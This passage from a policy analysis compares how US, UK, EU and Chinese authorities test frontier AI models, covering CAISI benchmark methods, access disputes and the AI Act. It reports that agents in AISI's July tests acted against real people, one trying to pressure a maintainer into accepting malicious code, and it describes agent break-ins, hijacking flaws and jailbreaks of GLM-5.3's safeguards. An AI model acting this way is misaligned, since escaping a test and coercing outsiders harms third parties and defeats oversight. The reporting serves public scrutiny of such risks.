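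CAISI has published some results favorable to Chinese models. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5 and more than ten points ahead of Opus 4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on that model. CAISI would probably have left these results out if it only wanted to advertise American products.

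### How the centre measures months behind

CAISI (2026) explains the method in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The centre uses a statistical technique from school testing, item response theory, with the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

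GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. CAISI also measures the gap in time, by finding the American model closest to DeepSeek's level. That was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference from its own estimate largely to the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Public tests are easier to train for, and CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, although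 nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench.

Other testers have found gaps of a similar size, at least for hacking, so CAISI did not invent the American lead, though it may have political reasons to announce one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Like CAISI, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so UK AISI's findings are only partly independent. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a separate research group, puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

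### Where the comparisons are weak

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' cloud services, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it was compared with and ran them on its own servers. The safeguard tests therefore included the American developers' external filters, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards from their training. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese models through their developers' own services might give different results.

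This is the right comparison for someone worried about criminals, who would download the weights too. It is less useful to a business that pays for Z.ai's hosted service, which may have its own filters. A business would also want to know what Z.ai does with customers' data, which a test of downloaded weights can't show.

For the capability tests, CAISI did the reverse and switched off the American models' outside filters, which ordinary customers can't do, so that refusals would not hide the models' skills. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building an attack without an obviously criminal purpose. An attacker may well do better with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses. A report that a Chinese model is months behind can therefore be accurate and still lead hospitals to underestimate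 the risk.

The cost comparisons depend even more on which American model is used. In 2025, CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left in that comparison after CAISI excluded those with much higher prices per unit of text. The British institute instead compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both could solve every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. Both methods are defensible, but they give very different impressions of how cheap Chinese models are.

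In December 2025, CAISI was still publishing the propaganda results that Representative Khanna later asked about. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no such result. The DeepSeek report came out on May 1, more than a month before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication, so that instruction can't fully explain the omission.

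### What the public learns about American models

Before it was renamed CAISI in June 2025, the AI Safety Institute published reports on American models. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint assessments of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before launch. NIST's list includes no similar reports on American models since the renaming. The list omits at least one report, on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may also omit one on an American model, though a series of such public reports would be hard to overlook.

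The published reports on Chinese models include scores for American models. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The GLM-5.2 report also shows how often American models complied with dangerous requests. The public therefore gets roughly equal information about the capabilities of the models that CAISI chooses for comparison.

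CAISI does not give buyers a report on what is wrong with an American model. A hospital considering GPT-5.5 can learn that the model beats GLM-5.2, but CAISI has not published an account of GPT-5.5's worst weaknesses.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, released on July 17, named the American models it used for comparison. Six days later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, and the two institutes did not explain the change. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the unnamed models' average on ExploitBench as 76.2%. No American model in the earlier report had come close to that, so the group probably included a newer model, such as Mythos 5.

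The usual reasons for confidentiality don't justify hiding the name of a model whose score is already in the report, especially if customers can use that model.

### The gap for open-weight models

In August, officials told the companies at the White House meeting that the voluntary review would not include open-weight models, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Nolan objects that this seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

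The gap is real, but the framework could have done less about it than the objection implies. The review is voluntary, and a Beijing company was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The companies that might have taken part are American and European, so the exclusion mostly changes how the government treats those companies.

Officials do not seem to have explained the exclusion in public. One possible reason is that early access for trusted partners gives defenders a head start only if the developer can keep the model from everyone else, which is impossible once the weights are released. But until release, a developer can keep an open-weight model as private as a closed one. It could give testers 30 days with the model before then, and the case for doing so is stronger than for a closed model because mistakes can't be undone once the weights are out.

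The other likely reason is competition. The administration wants the rest of the world to build on American open models, not Chinese ones, and a month's delay would make that harder. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, about two weeks before the framework was due. The Next Web reports that the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the launch "concerning" and warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

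Sacks's warning is a reasonable argument for keeping reviews short, but it doesn't show that there should be no reviews. The warning applies equally to closed models, which the administration does review.

### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed

The joint test of Kimi K3 gave some support to those who were less alarmed. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models gained it on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

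But in one of ten attempts K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that, once someone gives it access, the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. This result was preliminary, because the simulated network had no defenders and the way Moonshot was hosting the model limited the testing. The test also covered only hacking. A model can be near the frontier in general but well behind it at hacking, so Sacks and the testers could both be right.

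The gap in hacking ability soon narrowed. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and, according to Baptista and Chen, reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July. Different testers can get different scores from the same model, so the similarity between the GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scores may be partly luck. Even so, anyone could download a model with a similar reported score less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release.

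*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In their own tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had an obvious interest in the result. The exact percentage matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

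Z.ai did hold its own review. It withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

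OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days at the government's request, so the two delays were about equally long. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. That can work on Z.ai's own service, but it does little to stop someone running a downloaded copy from using those functions.

### Who gains from the exclusion

American developers of open-weight models avoid the review's delay but may lose customers to models that have been reviewed, as some feared in August. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the compliance company ZeroDrift, told PYMNTS that a question one bank had asked about federal testing would soon appear in every supplier questionnaire.

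PYMNTS argues that the summer's break-ins undercut the case for the exemption, but OpenAI and Anthropic both make closed models, so the argument is incomplete without a comparison to open-weight ones. An open-weight agent could get out in the same way and would be harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records afterwards, but if hundreds of organisations run the same open-weight agent on private servers, no single company has the records to search.

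### Intelligence and government purchases

The US government can also gather intelligence on Chinese models. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in the security agencies, concerns intelligence about foreign AI. American agencies can spy on a Chinese developer in ways that the law generally forbids against an American one, so they may know things about an unreleased Chinese model that they would not learn through any voluntary agreement. They are unlikely to publish what they learn, so outsiders can't infer from a modest public report on a Chinese model how much the government knows.

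The government also limits which AI models its own staff can use. Several agencies, including the Navy and NASA, barred DeepSeek from work devices or systems in early 2025. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. White House purchasing guidance from April 2025 told agencies to favour AI developed in the United States, which puts French suppliers at a disadvantage as well as Chinese ones.

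These measures restrict government buyers. They don't stop an American start-up from building its product on Kimi.

### Four models under the five parts

GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Ergo are both American, but GPT-5.6 is closed, while Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has open weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to release the weights on November 4, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Large 4 is an open-weight model from the Paris company Mistral.

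| | GPT-5.6 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | CAISI's, and the classified cyber test if OpenAI agrees | Outside the August framework; CAISI could still test it | CAISI could run the benchmarks it used on earlier Chinese models | CAISI could run the same benchmarks |
| Threshold | Classified NSA threshold | None known in practice | None known; CAISI measures the lag behind American models | None known |
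| Access | Before release, possibly with fewer safeguards | Full weights; earlier access only if Amazon agrees | Full weights once released, with little help expected from Moonshot | Full weights; Mistral might cooperate |
| Publication | No separate CAISI report on NIST's list | None on the list | None on the list, but earlier Kimi models got one | None on the list |
| Consequences | A delayed launch, a Commerce order or lost contracts | Officials could press Amazon to stop distributing it, but copies remain | Agencies could refuse to use it, but copies remain | American suppliers favoured; copies remain |

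The threshold row shows that American and Chinese models are measured differently. For a closed American model, the NSA's director asks whether its hacking ability exceeds a fixed level. For Chinese models, CAISI publishes how far they trail American ones. A model that stays eight months behind can be harmless one year and dangerous the next, because the American models keep improving. CAISI could also report how Chinese models compare with the fixed level, but outsiders would learn little from that while the threshold stays classified.

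Ergo and Large 4 get the least attention. If Amazon trained an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the August framework would apparently not cover it, and CAISI would have no duty to publish anything. Officials would presumably intervene somehow, as they did with Fable, but it would be too late once the weights were released.

### Should the standard be the same?

The best argument for equal treatment is that people outside the US government need to be able to trust the results. A bank in Brazil that reads CAISI's report on DeepSeek will notice that the centre belongs to the department that promotes American technology abroad. Lutnick's remark about "foreign AI" gives the bank more reason to doubt the report. CAISI's results agree with British and Epoch results, which should reassure the bank about the size of the gap, but not about what CAISI has chosen to leave out. One critical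 report on an American model would probably improve the centre's reputation more than several more reports on Chinese models.

Security tests could also become a disguised trade barrier. Trade rules have long dealt with this problem for physical goods, where a country might invent a safety rule that only its own manufacturers meet. CAISI's reports don't ban anything, so they are a weak barrier by themselves. The risk would grow if agencies or large companies began to require a federal test that foreign developers could not take. The purchasing guidance, by contrast, openly favours American products and doesn't need a test to do so.

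People who want different treatment usually give three reasons, and only one of them is really about nationality.

A 2017 Chinese law requires companies and other organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which is a serious objection to sending a hospital's records to a service run from China. The objection is weaker if the hospital downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, since, as UK AISI notes, no data then has to go back to the developer. The downloaded model could still contain a hidden backdoor. NIST gives CAISI the job of looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, but CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 include no such finding. Since backdoors are hard to find, a defence agency might still sensibly refuse to take the risk.

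The developer's lack of cooperation is a less convincing reason, because in some respects CAISI has better access to a Chinese open-weight model than to GPT-5.6. Testers do lose the weeks before release and the chance to ask engineers how the model works. But they get the weights, which an American developer may never give them, so they can run the model as often as they like. They could also remove its safeguards without permission, though CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2.

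The third reason is that nobody can recall the model after its release, which is equally true of Ergo and Large 4. This justifies treating open-weight models differently from closed ones, wherever they come from. It also supports a stricter review before release, but the August framework reportedly has none.

Most of the standard could be the same for foreign and domestic models. CAISI could run one public set of tests on every leading model soon after launch and report the results by model name in a single format. Where a foreign state might control the developer, the government could add checks for backdoors and data handling, and tell buyers which risks disappear when they run the model themselves. It would not need to treat a French model like a Chinese one. The consequences would still differ, because Commerce can order Anthropic, but not Moonshot, to withdraw a model.

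This would cause American developers some embarrassment, and a few might share less with CAISI before launch. Limiting the reports to released models, which CAISI could test as an ordinary customer, would remove most of that problem.

### How China reviews models

China's rules formally hold foreign and domestic models to the same standard. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service able to influence public opinion. A later technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Much of the testing concerns political content.

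The Measures cover any such service offered to the public in China, including foreign services. In practice, Chinese models are tested, but foreign developers have hardly any way into the market. The authorities can block a foreign service that doesn't comply, and guidance from 2024 told companies that build on someone else's model to use one that is already registered. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in mainland China.

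The Measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China. The review therefore doesn't clearly cover weights that a Chinese company posts for foreigners to download, although the authorities have plenty of informal influence over the company.

Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). But Franzen reports that the model scored 64% on an independent index of security skills, up from 41% for Kimi K3. Both could be true, since Moonshot could have limited the new model and still made it more capable than K3. No published government test, Chinese or American, seems to show how much Moonshot limited it.

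## How allied governments and the European Union get access to American models

A government that wants to test a closed American model before launch needs the developer's consent and, as Britain found in September 2026, perhaps the US government's as well. Britain relies on the developers' goodwill for access. The European Union has a legal right to inspect models, but this right is of little use for a model that isn't sold in Europe. Any government can download GLM-5.2 and test it for as long as it likes.

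### Britain's voluntary access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the leading developers have let it test their models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that they do so voluntarily and that Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. No British law requires developers to hand over their models, but they get free testing by skilled attackers and some credibility at launch.

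AISI often works with CAISI, its American counterpart. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says their joint research led to concrete security improvements at both companies, but does not describe them. OpenAI wrote at the time that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hijacking attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time, and then act as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. The same programme led Anthropic to redesign its protections against disguised requests.

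The two institutes were looking for different things, which is a good reason to have both. But these were fairly easy cases, since OpenAI could fix a flaw in a day without giving up a launch.

### What happened in AISI's July tests

AISI's tests in July 2026 produced a much more awkward result for both the developers and AISI. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what they could do if misused, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On July 28, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

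The agents were supposed to be solving hacking challenges, but in 10 of the 122 runs they also acted against real people and organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports 19 such actions between July 25 and 28, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

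The figures don't show that Mythos 5 behaves worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that depends on how many runs each model had. AISI tested versions of both models that customers couldn't buy, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* points out. AISI itself asked for caution in reading the results.

Still, a developer would struggle to produce this information alone. Anthropic and OpenAI can't easily get copies of each other's models with the filters off, but AISI could give both companies' models the same tasks. It published the result on August 4, a week after noticing the problem, and named the models. In October AISI (2026) followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. Readers can compare the two, which they can't do when a developer is the only source.

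AISI also made a serious mistake. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, so AISI had a prominent warning about hacking tests four days before its own agents went astray. The maintainer who received the malicious code had not agreed to take part in a British government experiment. The agents were discovered through their data traffic, up to three days after they started, which suggests that nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them.

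AISI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring of tests. It now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right principle, but it means every government that receives a model with weakened safeguards needs an expensive, well-guarded place to run it. A country that can't provide one probably shouldn't have that kind of access, even if it has good relations with Washington.

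### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to a set of approved American organisations. AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. At first it looked like the company's own decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

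On September 24, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both two days before Politico's report.

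An unnamed administration official gave Politico two reasons why the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back from British testers. The first was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, which Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. The second was that the developers are American. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

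The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. The official may have meant that American testers had always gone first, but then it's unclear why Britain lost its place only in September.

Britain said little in public. An official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately for a change, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Lobbying privately was probably sensible, because Britain had no legal right to the models and the companies could hardly side with it publicly against the US government, which had taken Anthropic's products off the market in June.

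It seems to have worked. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded to Reuters by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Google DeepMind's inclusion is a little odd, since the lab has its headquarters in London. Reports of the original request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

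Reports of the reversal don't make clear whether AISI now gets a model at the same time as CAISI or only afterwards, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that the original request made Britain wait for the American review, while the Telegraph described it as a request not to share models before release at all. Neither government seems to have published the request or its withdrawal, so the White House could make the same request again by telephone.

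### What Britain loses by going second

Suppose a developer finishes a model on September 1 and plans to release it on October 1. If American and British testers both start on September 1, each has a month. If the Americans go first and take the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, the British get the model on release day, and customers will already have it by the time the British find any flaws. The August framework reportedly directs companies to submit models as late as possible, which would leave even the first team less time to test before release.

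Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, but AISI is not an intelligence agency. The Americans could in principle pass on what they found, but a summary of someone else's test is a poor substitute for running one, because testers learn a lot from failed attempts and from trying whatever the last result suggests.

If AISI could test American models only after launch, the public would also lose its best chance of learning from an official source what a developer knew beforehand. CAISI no longer seems to publish separate reports on American models, while AISI has just published an unflattering one about two of them.

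The White House wants to secure American systems first, which is a reasonable basis for delaying some foreign access. If a model can find thousands of flaws, it makes sense to limit who has it while engineers write patches. But this argument applies mainly to users rather than testers. A few dozen British testers don't put American hospitals at risk unless they leak the model or lose control of it. AISI's July incident makes loss of control more plausible than it may sound, though officials did not cite the incident in the reports of the dispute. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, AISI is unlikely to be the easiest place to steal one.

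A government that controls the order of access can also use it as a favour or a threat in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. There is no evidence that this happened in September, but other governments have to plan for it, and they had reason to worry before then. European governments were already seeking Mythos for their own security tests in May, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), and the June directive then cut off every foreign user overnight.

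*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such episodes will push countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a shift would work against the US administration's goal of getting the world to use American AI.

### The European Union's legal route

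The EU relies on its AI Act rather than on an invitation. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

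The Commission's AI Office does the work, and its powers build up in stages:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the company.
2. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the company's service or by other technical means, including source code.
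3. Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to fix a problem, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million in fines. It could be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if the model turned out to be safe. CAISI can't impose comparable penalties.

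| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| Usual timing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Mainly after the model goes on sale in the EU |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty | A fine, or restrictions on the model |
| Models with safeguards removed | Developers have supplied them | The office could demand suitable access, but may have to argue about what that includes |
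| What could block it | The developer or the US government | A US order, an exemption, or a decision not to sell in the EU |

According to RUSI, the main difference is that the European rule has a published legal basis, while the American order's threshold is classified. A developer can read the European rule and challenge it in court.

The British approach has advantages, though. RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Companies tend to send engineers to a tester and lawyers to a regulator, and the engineers are more likely to mention a problem that nobody asked about. The EU also has no equivalent of the American preview. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, so officials may hear about the model before launch, but the company doesn't have to wait for them to test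 it.

The European Commission's power to demand access to a model also depends on whether the developer has placed it on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, so the model was apparently not on that market, and the Commission would have had little basis for demanding to see it. Europe's claim to see a model is therefore weakest when Washington restricts it most tightly.

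### Secrecy and exemptions in the AI Act

Under Article 78, European officials must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need and must store it securely. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. AISI might not qualify even with such an agreement, because it isn't a regulator. European officials and AISI could therefore each hold part of the evidence about the same model and have no easy way to combine it.

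The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version of Claude built only for the NSA would be exempt, but the version Anthropic sells to a bank in Frankfurt would still be covered.

The other exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, could decide the first big case. After break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, the Commission had by mid-October asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

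Their argument is decent for a model that existed only inside OpenAI, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released broadly a week before Hugging Face reported the break-in. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the real world, but a company would find it awkward to argue that a break-in at another firm was still laboratory work. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, which makes little sense if development is always exempt.

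The dates may cause the Commission more trouble, because the known break-ins happened before its power to fine began on August 2. A penalty for the July events would invite a legal challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had left the underlying weakness in place afterwards, or gave a misleading answer in the autumn.

### When Brussels asks for what Washington keeps secret

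If the European Commission asked OpenAI for everything it knows about a model's hacking abilities, OpenAI's answer would depend on where each piece of information came from.

| What the Commission wants | Washington's hold on it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests and incident logs | Usually weak, though export rules may cover some technical details | OpenAI hands them over in confidence |
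| Use of a model on sale in Europe | None, unless Commerce issues another export order | The AI Office runs its own tests |
| CAISI's unclassified findings | Any confidentiality terms in the testing agreement | OpenAI asks CAISI for permission |
| The NSA's test results or threshold | Classified | OpenAI refuses |

The last request could force the company to break either American or European law. An employee with a clearance who gave the NSA's results to Brussels could go to prison, but the AI Act has no clear exception for a company that withholds information because a foreign government has classified it. American courts have been unsympathetic in the reverse situation. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not prevent an American judge from demanding them.

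The Commission probably wouldn't fine a company for obeying American criminal law, since it has to keep fines proportionate. It could ask the US government for the information instead. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information provides a lawful channel, but it doesn't oblige the US government to send anything.

The Commission would usually do better to avoid the dispute and test the model itself. European experts can measure the same ability the NSA measured, though they would lack the NSA's best test questions. They also would not find out whether the Americans had discovered a weakness that the company then left unfixed. But the Commission could use its own evidence in a decision without anyone's permission.

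Incident reports should be even easier for allied governments and the EU to get. President Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, which did not specify the legal basis. Even if Washington keeps those reports secret, the developer has its own logs, and sending a copy to the White House doesn't make them U.S. government secrets.

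The hardest case would be a letter from the US Commerce Department that let a company keep selling a model in Europe but barred it from giving European regulators deeper access. The European Commission could then restrict the model for lack of evidence. Either side could keep the model from Europeans, but neither could make the other share what it knew.

### Would common rules settle who sees what?

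On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His office's announcement lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Disclosure and independent checks are the parts that affect access, but Burnham has not yet said who would receive the disclosures or what the checkers could examine. Settling these details through the G20 is harder because China and Russia are members. American developers won't describe an unrepaired weakness to the Chinese government, and no American government would let them. The members could therefore agree on a duty to disclose only if it were very general, or if each company reported to its own government. The second version might be useful, but Britain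 would still have to wait for the American government to share information, as it did in September.

The Compact could still help by getting more countries to require incident reports, but it will need American support to do much more. Butcher expects Britain and the United States to clash over regulation, since Trump has argued that developers should largely police themselves.

Narayan's domestic plans are more modest and more definite. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report, he planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give companies running critical infrastructure tighter duties to report AI-related breaches. The amendment would specify who must report to whom, but the information would come from the companies that were breached, and AISI would not gain access to unreleased models.

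RUSI comes closer to the right question in asking who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for people left out. It wants an industry-wide standard, partly so that each lab doesn't have to negotiate alone with a government that can hurt it. But the wording of such a standard matters a lot. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that helps companies comply with the AI Act, already asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

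A short agreement between Britain and the United States would probably improve access more than a long one among twenty governments. It could require AISI to meet an agreed security standard, after which AISI and CAISI would receive the same version of a model on the same day. It could also require each institute to tell the other about serious weaknesses before launch. The two institutes have worked this way before, including on Kimi K3 in July. The United States would give up its head start over British testers, but it could still delay access for British banks and other users while American engineers patched their systems. The agreement would have to be public, because otherwise nobody outside the two governments and the companies would know if the White House stopped following it.
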